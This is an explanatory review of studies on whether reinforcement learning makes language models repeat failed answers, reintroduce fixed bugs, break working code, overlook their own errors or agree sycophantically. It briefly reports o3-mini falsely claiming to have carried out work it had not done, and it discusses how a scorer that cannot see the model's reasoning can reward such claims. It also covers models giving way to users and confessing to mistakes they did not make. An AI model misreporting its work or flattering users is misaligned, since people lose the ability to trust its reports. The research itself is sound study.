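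The models also changed their positions on controversial questions. Nam and colleagues collected yes-or-no answers to 56 claims, such as whether employers may use tracking to monitor employees, then planted the opposite of each model's usual answer in the conversation. The three large models departed from their usual position less than 5% of the time without a planted answer, 28% of the time when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier replies, and 18% when the user expressed it. Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, can't explain why the models' own supposed replies had more influence. Claude reversed itself most often, at 39.5%, although planted replies had barely reduced its accuracy on the geometry problems. Models may be more likely to stay consistent with an earlier reply when a question has no checkable answer.

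The user in these conversations asks the same question five times and never objects, so the model has little reason to think its answer was wrong. In Sutskever's two-bug loop, the user complains every time. Nam and colleagues' results therefore fit better with mistakes that nobody notices, such as a bug in code the user is already building on.

### Whether RL strengthens the habit

Copying probably originates in pre-training and occurs in small models that have not had the heavy RL of frontier systems, so heavy RL isn't necessary for a model to repeat a failed answer. The results for GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini don't show whether RL makes the habit stronger or weaker, because there were no pre-RL versions to compare them with.

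Nam and colleagues made that comparison for three small chat models. They trained one copy of each with ordinary single-turn RL on multiple-choice questions, and another copy on the same kind of questions with wrong answers planted in the prompts. Both copies earned a reward only for a correct final answer. The table shows accuracy with three wrong replies planted in the context, averaged separately over three tests of knowledge and logic and three of social reasoning.

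| Model and type of test | Before this RL | After ordinary RL | After RL with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, knowledge and logic | 40.2% | 39.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5, social reasoning | 42.6% | 46.3% | 62.7% |
| Gemma 2, knowledge and logic | 22.2% | 28.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemma 2, social reasoning | 15.4% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3, knowledge and logic | 58.8% | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3, social reasoning | 45.8% | 47.3% | 65.2% |

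Ordinary RL usually changed the scores little, except for Gemma, which improved. When the mistake came from the user instead, the one large loss was in Qwen2.5's accuracy on school science questions, which fell from 71.6% to 14.4% even though it had trained on those questions. Some of Qwen2.5's other scores after training are identical to two decimal places in both conditions, which suggests an error in the published table. RL can thus make a model more vulnerable to a misleading prompt, but it did not consistently harm these models.

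Training with planted errors helped much more. Nam and colleagues report that, relative to ordinary RL, it raised accuracy by 43% when earlier replies were wrong and by 60% when users made mistakes. Adding planted errors to a different method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, also raised its accuracy by about 35%. As in the multi-attempt experiments, the situations a model practises seem to matter more than whether the training is RL.

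Some of the gain may come from models learning to avoid whichever option was already in the context, which could earn more reward because the planted answers were always wrong. After this training, Gemma answered 14.1% of GPQA questions correctly with nothing planted, but 33.8% when the context contained three wrong replies. The second score is about the one in three it would get by guessing among the remaining options. A model that avoids options this way would also reject a user's correct suggestion. Nam and colleagues planted only wrong answers when they tested the trained models, so they couldn't have detected this.

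Training with planted errors did not reliably help the models correct their own mistakes. Nam and colleagues gave each model three attempts at the GPQA questions, with its earlier answers in the context and no feedback. Over the three attempts, the Qwen2.5 copy trained with planted errors reached 41.9%, compared with 40.9% after ordinary RL and 36.9% before either kind of training. For Qwen3 the figures were 54.0%, 53.0% and 54.0%. Only Gemma gained clearly from the planted errors, reaching 34.9% instead of 26.8%. Nam and colleagues explain that ignoring a misleading answer restores a skill the model already has, whereas correcting its own mistake may require solving a problem it couldn't solve before.

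## Studies of repeated debugging

Most of the experiments so far used questions with one short answer, where an attempt is either right or wrong. A code change, however, can fix one bug and cause another. In Sutskever's two-bug loop, fixing the first bug introduces a second, and fixing the second brings back the first. Several groups have observed both kinds of failure in models that edited the same code over many rounds.

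### Fixing code without seeing its history

Wang-Lin and colleagues studied the simplest version of the loop. They picked 20 competitive programming problems at random and, for each problem, took 40 C++ programs that people had submitted, some correct and some not. A typical program was about 40 lines long. A model received a program with a request to fix any bugs, and whatever it returned went into the same prompt for the next round. The prompt contained no test results, no record of earlier rounds, and no description of what the program was for, so the model had to guess the program's purpose from the code.

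The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen2.5. Each either rewrote the whole file or replaced one passage to fix the most important bug. At temperature 0, once a program recurs, everything after it repeats too, so the researchers stopped each run at the first repeat. If the model had returned the program unchanged, the run had settled. Otherwise it had entered a bug-fixing cycle, in which the model would make and undo the same changes forever.

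One published cycle turns on the length of a stretch of text. In one round the model argues that the length should be l − k + 1, because l marks the last character. In the next round it argues that l − k + 1 is wrong, because l can stop one character earlier. Either argument would look reasonable to someone who read it alone. (The edits printed beside these arguments run in the opposite direction, so either the model did the reverse of what it argued or the listing has the lines swapped.)

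Cycles were much more common, and longer, when the model changed one passage at a time. Wang-Lin and colleagues suspect that a model can often write only one correct version of a given program. It can produce that version when it rewrites the file, but when it has to patch somebody else's version, it may always judge the code wrong, even when the code is correct.

They summarised each setup by its repair rate α, the chance that an incorrect program becomes correct in the next round, and its damage rate β, the chance that a correct program becomes incorrect. When Gemini replaced single passages in programs that started out correct, α was 0.062 and β was 0.293.

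At these rates, the share of correct programs would eventually settle at about 17%. If a share p is correct now, the share after one more round is p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α. It stops changing when the model breaks as many programs as it repairs, so pβ = (1 − p)α and p = α/(α + β) = 0.062/0.355. Out of 1,000 programs, about 175 would then be correct, and each round would break about 51 of those and repair about 51 of the other 825. If all the programs were correct at the start, 71% would be correct after one round and 27% after five.

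The formula assumes that a program's chance of being repaired or broken depends only on whether it is correct now. The measured rates don't quite fit that assumption, because they change with the starting point. The table shows Gemini's rates at temperature 0 and the long-run share that each pair implies.

| Edits | Programs at the start | Repair rate α | Damage rate β | α/(α + β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
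| One passage | Correct | 0.062 | 0.293 | 17% |
| One passage | Incorrect | 0.023 | 0.261 | 8% |
| Whole file | Correct | 0.040 | 0.165 | 20% |
| Whole file | Incorrect | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58% |

With one-passage edits, the model was better at repairing programs it had broken itself than programs people had got wrong, perhaps because its own mistakes were smaller. In real runs, the model also never edits a program again once it has accepted it, whereas under the formula every program remains open to damage. The 17% therefore shows how unequal the two rates are, and should not be read as a prediction of the result at the end of a run.

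In this setup, hiding the history from the model is enough to produce the two-bug loop. There are finitely many programs of limited length, so a run at temperature 0 must either settle or repeat itself. It settles if the model calls the program finished or proposes an edit that changes nothing, for example because the passage to be replaced isn't in the code. If the model keeps making real changes, it must eventually return to an earlier program, and nothing in its input shows that it has already tried and rejected l − k. In Sutskever's story the user supplies the complaints, so the loop doesn't require an overeager model. If the model's input contained only the latest code and complaint, restoring the first bug could look like a good fix for the second.

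Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a direction in the Qwen model's internal activations that controls how readily it edits programs. They computed it by taking the model's activations on programs it was confident had a bug and subtracting its average activations on programs it was confident were correct. Pushing the activations against this direction stopped the editing altogether, so every correct program stayed correct and no incorrect one was repaired. Pushing them along it made the model edit more. When asked about a program that prints "Hello, World!", the model then wrote that it "is correct and contains a bug". Neither change made the model better at telling correct code from buggy code. The experiment can't show which stage of training made the model so eager to edit.

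### Old code and old bugs that come back

Models also add back deleted code in longer automated runs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examines 121 runs of systems in which a model repeatedly modifies a program to improve it. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five iterations before. The share rose during 118 of the runs, and the pattern held for all five models tested.

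That figure probably overstates how often a model reversed a decision. Some lines match only because they are common, such as a closing bracket, and matches become more likely as deleted lines accumulate during a run. Undoing a failed experiment is also the right thing to do in a search. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) defines the "reimplementation loop", a measure closer to Sutskever's example. It counts program elements that appear, disappear and later reappear across turns.

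*Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) tests whether an outdated test report can lead a model to reintroduce a fixed bug. One of its tasks is a cipher that shifts each letter by four places. An earlier version of the program had shifted letters by 12, and the current version was correct. When the experimenters gave a 7-billion-parameter model the correct program and a test report from the old one, the model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The inputs and expected outputs in the report were accurate, but the claim that the current program had failed on them was false.

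This model damaged correct programs on only 4 of the 27 tasks. A 14-billion-parameter model didn't damage the cipher program but damaged programs on 12 of the 27 tasks. On two of those tasks, it broke the program in all five runs with the outdated report, compared with none and one of five in the matched control runs, so the outdated report was clearly responsible there. In an ordinary coding session, old test output can easily stay in the context after the code has changed. A model can thus bring back an old bug because it can't see the history, as in the experiments of Wang-Lin and colleagues, or because it treats an outdated part of the history as current.

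### Losing features with the whole conversation in view

Keeping the earlier messages in a conversation, as real chats usually do, doesn't prevent regressions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, 2026) turned 542 short Python exercises into conversations of eight turns. The model first solves the exercise. The user then asks it to validate the inputs, accept numbers written as text, cache results, add a feature, turn the function into a class, add logging and usage statistics, and finally speed up the algorithm. With each request, the user tells the model to preserve what already works. After every turn, the researchers reran the exercise's original tests, changing only how the tests called the code once it had become a class.

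All six models got worse, ending with a lower score than they started with on 40% to 73% of tasks. The table gives the average share of original tests passed. Its last column covers only the exercises that a model solved perfectly at the first turn.

| Model | First turn | Last turn | Solved exercises that ended up failing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6% | 75.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 72.4% | 3.0% |
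| Qwen3, 32 billion | 72.7% | 57.9% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 84.5% | 55.0% | 14.3% |
| R1-distilled, 32 billion | 77.5% | 51.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 76.1% | 31.6% | 34.2% |

For five of the models, the largest loss came at the second or third turn, when the user asked for validation and for more kinds of input. Four of the researchers classified 384 failures by cause. In 55.7% of them, the new code conflicted with an earlier requirement, and in 21.1% the model seemed to have lost all or part of one. Another 10.7% occurred because the code grew too large or lost pieces, and the remaining 12.5% were mistakes in the first answer.

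The most common conflict was over-guarding, in which new validation rejects inputs that the exercise allows. For example, if a function should return 0 for an empty list, a model asked to add validation might make it raise an error instead. Because the old requirement is still in the context, this is closer to Sutskever's description of a model with too narrow a focus than simple forgetting would be. But the researchers inferred the causes from the finished code, which can't always show whether the model overlooked the rule about empty lists or misjudged it.

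The researchers also tried two remedies. One added a recap of all the earlier requirements to each new request. The other ran the old tests after each turn and, if the score had dropped, gave the model its last good version and the number of failed tests and let it try once more. DeepSeek-V3's final score rose from 75.8% to 80.1% with the recap and to 87.9% with the tests. Llama's rose from 31.6% to 35.8% with the recap and to 47.3% with the tests. Using both was slightly worse than using the tests alone.

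DeepSeek-V3's gains are smaller than they look, because its first answers happened to score about 3.5 points higher in the runs with remedies, even though the remedies start only at the second turn. From the first turn to the last, its score fell 11.8 points without help, 11.1 with the recap and 3.2 with the tests. Reminding the model of the requirements therefore did almost nothing, which fits the finding that forgetting was not the main problem. The result for testing is strong but partly follows from the setup, because the same tests decide when to retry and measure the final score. The tests also don't check whether the new caching or logging works, so a retry that skipped the new request could still score well.

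Failures can also carry over without the model undoing anything. *ChainSWE* (2026) has agents fix several bugs one after another in real software projects. In one project, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to the second bug by writing a script that reproduced it, but never changed the faulty file. Its patch for the third bug was correct when applied to a properly repaired copy of the project, but several tests failed in its own copy, where the second repair was missing. Someone looking only at the last step could easily take this for a new mistake. In another case, the agent caused an ordinary regression by breaking a previously passing test while fixing a bug.

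### Agents that build on their own code

Professional programmers mostly extend code over months, and early decisions constrain later ones. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) imitates this with 36 problems split into 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, an agent might write a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add support for other programming languages, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections. The agent starts each checkpoint with its earlier code and a new specification, but without the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests.

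No agent completed any of the 36 problems. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests, including those carried over from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. When Orlanski and colleagues ignored the carried-over tests, its score was 28.1%. So at almost half of the checkpoints where it passed every new test, it failed at least one carried-over test. That share is an upper limit on regressions, because a feature that never worked also fails the carried-over tests at every later checkpoint.

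Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code deteriorated. They gave each function a mass, its number of independent paths multiplied by the square root of its number of lines, and defined "structural erosion" as the share of total mass in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a program with one function of 20 paths and 100 lines (mass 200) and four functions of 5 paths and 25 lines each (mass 25 apiece) has an erosion of 200/300, or 67%. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in 473 human-written Python projects. It rose over the course of 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects' histories.

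In one extreme example, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, with separate, nearly identical code for each of seven command-line options. Still, erosion had almost no correlation with whether an agent passed the next checkpoint, and only a weak one with how much that checkpoint cost. Messy code of this kind is expensive, but the data don't show that it makes agents fail.

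Telling the agents to avoid messy code cut GPT-5.5's erosion by more than half but also lowered its share of fully passed checkpoints from 14.8% to 9.2%. Most models' code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

Newer models have barely improved on the main score. GPT-6 Astra has the best result on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, passing 32 of 196 checkpoints (16.3%), compared with 29 for GPT-5.5. Newer models have improved more on the basic tests for each checkpoint, where Claude Opus 5.5 reached 74.0% and GPT-5.5 reached 66.8%.

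### Why later attempts fix fewer bugs

In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) measured how quickly repeated debugging becomes less effective. They gave 18 models the 164 short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, allowing one initial attempt and five rounds of debugging per problem. They fitted the curve E(t) = E₀e^(−λt), where E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t and a larger λ means a faster decline. Most models lost 60–80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts.

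Differences in difficulty between problems could alone produce this decline, as they could in Yang's data on retries. Suppose a model solves half the problems with probability 0.9 on each attempt and the other half with probability 0.1, however often it has failed before. The first attempt would solve 50% of all the problems, the second another 9% and the third another 4.5%.

A better test in the same study gave each model six attempts per problem with and without a fresh start. Either the model kept debugging in a single conversation, or the harness cleared the conversation partway through and gave it the original problem again. The researchers tried restarting at two different points, and each of the nine models solved more problems with at least one of these restarts than without one. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 72.6% to 82.3%, or 16 more problems. Problem difficulty can't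 explain the improvement, since the problems were the same. But some gains were tiny, choosing the better of two restarts favours the method, and two models did slightly worse with the earlier restart.

The benefit of clearing the conversation is consistent with the copying effect seen in the experiments on context. However, HumanEval is too easy to be very informative about stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 93.9% of the problems on the first attempt and all of them within about two attempts, so there was no decline to measure.

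### Single repairs by stronger agents

The loop can start only if a repair leaves something wrong, and repairs by stronger agents still often do on hard security problems. For *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the password-manager company 1Password had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as Linux and Chrome, each of which needed changes in several places. The researchers generated 6,480 patches and discarded 400 because the model had searched for the official fix.

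Of the rest, 26.0% closed the hole and changed nothing else of importance. Another 20.1% closed it but altered unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones, similar to the over-guarding that Ma and colleagues found. The other 53.9% left the hole open, opened a new one, or both. 1Password's summary doesn't separate these last outcomes, so the 53.9% can't be read as the rate at which repairs create new bugs.

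More than a third of the patches that closed the hole blocked the known route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. For a flaw in the Spring AI library, both models often escaped particular characters in the input, which makes the software treat them as plain text. This can stop the known attack, but a differently written one may still get through. The robust repair was to use a restricted component in place of the one that ran the input as code.

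When the prompt gave correct guidance about the bug, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong about the cause or the repair. A bug may therefore keep coming back partly because the user misdescribed it.

These were separate attempts at the same repairs, not a series of repairs to the same code, so the study measures how a loop might begin but not whether one follows. 1Password acknowledges criticism that its limits on cost and tools may have hurt the agents' performance. CyberScoop noted that the study didn't include newer models such as Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

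### No version from before RL

These studies show that models break working code, restore code they have removed and sometimes get stuck in loops. None of the studies compares a model before and after RL, so they don't show whether RL causes any of these problems.

The closest thing to an RL-tuned model in Ma and colleagues' data is the R1-distilled model, which had no RL of its own. It finished at 51.7%, below Qwen3-32B at 57.9%, and the researchers conclude that specialising in reasoning doesn't seem to help. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the distilled model lost fewer points than Qwen2.5-Coder, a model of the same size that specialises in code. Most of its trouble came at the third turn, when its score fell from 71.3% to 24.7% and the average length of its programs rose from 47 to 175 lines. Its score recovered to 47.6% at the next turn, so the drop looks more like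 the result of rambling or badly formatted output than a permanent loss of features.

One pair of models in Adnan and Kuhn's study seems to suggest the opposite. Phi-4-reasoning's effectiveness declined more slowly than Phi-4's (λ of 0.61 against 0.77), and debugging raised its score by 22 points, compared with 10. Adnan and Kuhn attribute this to a better ability to correct errors. But Phi-4-reasoning had far more errors to correct, because it solved only 59.1% of the problems on the first attempt, against 83.5% for Phi-4. Of the problems each model missed at first, Phi-4-reasoning eventually fixed 54% and Phi-4 fixed 59%. Adnan and Kuhn also suspect that some of Phi-4-reasoning's early failures were answers that their software couldn't parse. Phi-4-reasoning also learned by imitation, like the R1-distilled model.

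Wang-Lin and colleagues' loop would be an easy way to run the missing comparison, since it needs only a model, a set of programs and their tests. If RL for debugging teaches models to see bugs in correct code, as Zhan and colleagues reported, the damage rate should be higher after RL than before, even if the repair rate also improved.

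## Tests of whether models notice and stand by what they said before

Sutskever also suspected that RL leaves models somewhat unaware. The debugging studies can't test this, because a model that restores an old bug may have overlooked the earlier messages or may have considered them and still chosen badly.

"Unaware" could describe several failures. The model's earlier output may be missing from its context, or the model may have the output but fail to recognise a mistake in it. The model may also give a sound answer and then abandon it because the user objects. To avoid the two-bug loop, a model needs to have the first program in its context, connect it with the user's first complaint, and keep the first fix while making the second. RL may not affect all of these failures in the same way.

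### Correcting errors in the model's own text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models leave their own errors uncorrected because they can't spot them or for some other reason. Each test pairs a question with a wrong answer. In one version, the wrong answer appears in the user's message. In the other, the same words appear in the model's own reply, as if it had just written them, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the user's error but leaves its own has the necessary knowledge and isn't using it.

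Tsui measures the difference with the "blind spot", which is calculated by dividing how often the model reaches the right answer after its "own" error by how often it does so after the user's, then subtracting the result from 1. On grade-school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model recovered from 65.2% of the user's errors and 1.9% of its own, a blind spot of 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%.

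Across 14 open models that don't write long reasoning before they answer, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as answering 3 to "1 + 1", to real mistakes in solutions written by language models. Larger commercial models had the problem too. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors when they came from the user but only 42.7% when they appeared in its own reply.

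Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the position in the conversation. A model replying to a user has to write something, but a model that has just written "The answer is 3" can stop. Some of the blind spot may therefore come from a tendency to end a reply once it contains an answer.

Tsui also changed the models' internal activations. The average difference between a model's activations in the two versions gives a direction that represents whose turn the error is in. After Tsui shifted the activations towards the "user's error" side, Llama recovered from 31.4% of its own errors on the grade-school problems, up from 1.9%. A shift of the same size in a random direction raised the rate only to 2.8%. The same method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's rate from 19.0% to 60.8%. Both models could therefore correct many errors that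 they normally left alone.

Those errors were inserted, though, and models have more trouble catching errors they make themselves. Tsui took mistakes that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known the right answer for most of the rest. The 64.5% figure comes from the controlled test and is weak evidence of how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use.

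### What reasoning models do differently

Reasoning models do much better on this test than the other models, with blind spots that are small or even negative. Because RL is usually a large part of their training, this is evidence against the idea that RL makes models less able to notice their own errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, which forces the model to keep writing, brings the other models close to the same level. The table shows how often each model reached the right answer after an error in its own reply, averaged over the three sets of questions.

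| Model without long reasoning | Accuracy | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 56.7% | 90.2% | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning off | 11.7% | 86.8% | Same model, reasoning on | 84.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning off | 10.4% | 86.0% | Same model, reasoning on | 84.5% |
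| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 4.5% | 79.3% | Same model, reasoning on | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning off | 32.8% | 85.6% | Same model, reasoning on | 87.6% |

The Qwen3 rows compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Its developers applied RL and then more fine-tuning, which put both modes into a single set of parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered from 89.4% of its errors with reasoning on and 4.5% with reasoning off. RL had evidently not removed the ability to recover, but it hadn't made the model use that ability in both modes either. A user who picks a fast mode may therefore get a model that overlooks mistakes it would catch with reasoning on.

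The other two pairs don't isolate RL, because the reasoning models also had supervised training on worked solutions. That training may be enough to improve self-correction without RL. Tsui fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples that include corrections. Its recovery from its own errors rose from 13.6% to 61.9% on the trivial questions and from 1.9% to 36.3% on the grade-school problems. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model seems to have learned to check its work more than it learned new facts. The blind spot shrank by 76%, though partly because the model got worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three sets.

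The R1-distilled Llama models, which had no RL of their own, show the same effect. The 70-billion-parameter model recovered from 91.6% of its own errors on the grade-school problems and 88.9% of the user's errors.

Still, the text these models imitated came from reasoning models, and RL may be why it contains so many corrections. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in fine-tuning datasets. The median example had none in five ordinary datasets, but 30 in one large collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. The count is a crude measure of correction, since longer texts contain more of these words whether or not they correct anything.

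Tsui's explanation is that people who write example answers or choose between them favour polished text. If one solution reaches 42 directly and another makes a sign error, catches it and then reaches 42, a person comparing them will probably prefer the direct one. A program that checks only the final number gives both the same score. On this account, preference rewards discourage models from correcting themselves, while verifiable rewards do not. Tsui tested the effect of supervised examples but did not train models with and without preference rewards, so the claim about preference rewards is untested.

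These tests cover errors that the model has just written and nobody has pointed out. In the two-bug loop, the error is several messages back and the user has already pointed it out. A model that scores well on Tsui's benchmark may still forget, two messages later, why it changed the code.

### Telling its own words from inserted ones

Tsui, and Nam and colleagues, both inserted text into a model's replies that the model had not written. Their results would mean something different if models could tell. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied this question in Anthropic's models. Because a model asked about its internal states could make up a plausible answer, Lindsey added the internal representation of a known concept to the model's activations and checked whether its report about itself changed accordingly.

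In some settings, the models noticed the added concept and named it correctly. They could also, to some extent, recall their earlier internal states and distinguish them from text they had received as input. Some models could use this ability to tell their own replies from words the experimenter had inserted as if the model had written them. The most capable models generally did best, but the pattern varied with how developers had trained each model after pre-training.

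That last result means later training can change how well a model keeps track of what it produced. It doesn't show the direction of RL's effect, because the comparison is between different models, not one model before and after an RL stage. The models' ability to keep track was also unreliable. Even so, the result suggests caution about every experiment with planted replies, since a model that detects the insertion may treat the text as less its own than an answer it really gave.

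### Reasoning that disappears between turns

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it replies, and users usually see at most a summary of that reasoning. At the next turn, the software may leave the reasoning out of the model's context while keeping all the visible messages.

Suppose a model works out in its reasoning that a simple date function mishandles time zones, and replaces it with a longer one. Its reply contains only the new code. The user then complains that the new function is slow. If the reasoning is no longer in the context, the model can see both functions but not why it abandoned the simple one, so going back to it looks like a good fix. This could produce the two-bug loop even in a short chat, where missing history would otherwise be an unlikely explanation.

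Systems have differed in how much of a model's earlier reasoning they keep. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that o3 and o4-mini's reasoning is discarded after each turn. OpenAI also reports training these models with large-scale RL on their reasoning, so a user who saw one contradict itself couldn't tell whether the RL or the missing reasoning was responsible. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the guide for GPT-5.5, still describes reasoning as discarded between the steps of a conversation, except in runs of tool calls, where it advises developers to send back all the reasoning since the user's last message. Older documentation from Anthropic likewise says that its service can strip reasoning from previous turns.

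With the newer GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, developers can let the model see its available reasoning from all earlier turns, which OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* calls persisted reasoning. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is generally better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying coherent in long tasks, but this setting is unlikely to explain the improvement because both models support it.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains when current Claude models can use their earlier reasoning. The application has to send the conversation back unchanged. If it edits an earlier message or changes the list of tools, the reasoning that followed may become unusable. Switching models can also make earlier reasoning unavailable. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning and answers without it, but Fable 5.1 can read it again when the conversation returns to that model. Someone who switches to a cheaper model halfway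 through a debugging session may therefore bring back the problem of missing history without realising it.

A 2026 bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, showed what happens when a capable model loses its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company changed the tool on March 26 so that users could resume old sessions faster. The software was supposed to clear older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, but the bug made it do so at every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. Claude kept working, but "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

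The models were Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 throughout, so this roughly resembles an experiment in which only the harness changes. However, Anthropic published no measurements of repetition, and for part of the period the tool also had a lower default level of reasoning, which users had noticed too. The company's own use and tests did not at first reproduce the problems. Users who found Claude repetitive that spring could easily have blamed its training, but the repetition caused by this bug came from the harness.

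Missing history can't explain every false statement a model makes about its own work. Halstead and Westover describe o3-mini being asked to carry out a program exactly as written and report the result. Reasoning models given such requests sometimes claimed to have done the work when their reasoning showed that they had not. That reasoning was still in the context when the model wrote the false claim.

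Halstead and Westover suggest that the cause may be deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about its safety policies. In that training, the model that scores an answer isn't shown the reasoning behind it, so claiming to have followed every step could score as high as actually following them. This would be a problem with RL, but it would come from giving the scorer too little information, not necessarily from training on a narrow range of tasks. They also offer other hypotheses, and the example alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

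### Agreeing with the user

In Sutskever's story, the model agrees effusively with each complaint. The user is right both times, so the agreement is accurate. A model is sycophantic only when it gives way to a user who is wrong. In Tsui's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 87.7% of the user's errors even on the hardest set of mathematics problems. Those errors were checkable, and the user did not insist on them. On contested questions with no checkable answer, the large models tested by Nam and colleagues gave way more often.

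Preference rewards can favour agreement even when people prefer it only slightly. Suppose a user wrongly says that a correct program has a bug. Reply A thanks the user and changes the code, and reply B explains why the code is right. Developers commonly train the reward model so that the probability of people preferring A to B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), where r is the score. If people choose A 60% of the time, its score must be higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

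RL can turn this small difference into a strong tendency to agree. With a penalty of weight β for moving away from the starting model, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β), where π₀ is its probability in the starting model. If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the agreeable one becomes exp(4.05), or about 58, times as likely as the other. In this invented example, the model would agree 98% of the time, although people preferred agreement only 60% of the time.

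Verifiable rewards don't create the same pressure, because an apology has no effect on whether a program passes its tests. If the tests cover both bugs, a reply that fixes the second by restoring the first scores 0. So "you're so right" more likely comes from preference rewards, or from supervised examples with the same tone, than from RL on automatically graded tasks. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, single-turn RL with verifiable rewards made a model less likely to change correct answers to wrong ones when a message hinted at an error.

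Depending on how the task is designed, training could make a model too compliant even without rewarding it for pleasing people. If a task tests only for the latest complaint, the model can bring back the first bug and still get full credit. Multi-attempt training of the kind Liu and colleagues used gives the model no practice in standing by a correct answer.

Training a model to admit its mistakes can also lead it to admit mistakes it didn't make. OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-5 to confess when it had broken the rules, and *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports its results on five tests of hallucination, or made-up facts. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it admitted about 93% of its hallucinations. But it also confessed to a hallucination it hadn't produced in 11% of cases, while in 42.2% it correctly reported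 none. It therefore confessed falsely in about one in five of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated. A coding model with the same habit might report bugs in correct code.

### Rewarding a model for looking back

Developers can also use RL to teach a model to refer back to earlier messages in a conversation. Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to copy the relevant ones into its reasoning before it answers. If a customer asks whether a discount applies to a booking, the model first quotes the messages that give the customer's membership level, the price and the branch.

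They first trained the model with supervised learning on examples written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also marked the smallest set of earlier messages needed for each answer. RL then rewarded the model for correct formatting, for citing the right messages and for an answer close in meaning to the reference. The citation reward is 2.5 × (overlap ÷ union) − 1.25, where the overlap is the number of messages in both the model's set and the reference set, and the union is the number in either. If messages 3 and 7 are correct, citing just those two earns 1.25. Adding message 9 lowers the reward to about 0.42, citing only message 3 earns 0, and citing only message 9 earns −1.25. The model therefore can't do well by copying the whole conversation.

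| Training | Recall of the right messages | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples and RL | 92.5% | 78.9% |
| Without RL | 85.3% | 74.1% |
| Without supervised examples | 81.0% | 72.2% |

RL improved the model's use of its history, contrary to what we would expect if Sutskever's suggestion applied to all RL. Pang and colleagues describe removing RL as the most damaging change, but their figures show a larger drop without the supervised examples. The result also comes from a single small model. Because the reward directly targets the skill they measured, the result doesn't show whether RL on unrelated tasks weakens that skill.

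In conversations of eight turns, the model had recalled what it needed in 56.1% of the remaining errors. At 32 turns the share was 38.8%, and missing an important message had become almost as common a cause, at 35.9%. Varshney and Yadav similarly found that their model listed the user's current rules correctly and still followed withdrawn ones. For a coding model, a reward for citing the first bug report would need to be paired with a test that the first fix still works.

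## Whether skill from narrow training carries over

RL taught Pang and colleagues' model to cite earlier messages because the reward measured exactly that. Much of RL's success also seems to come on tests that closely resemble the training task. If Sutskever is right to suspect that RL tasks imitate benchmarks, little of the skill carries over to other tasks.

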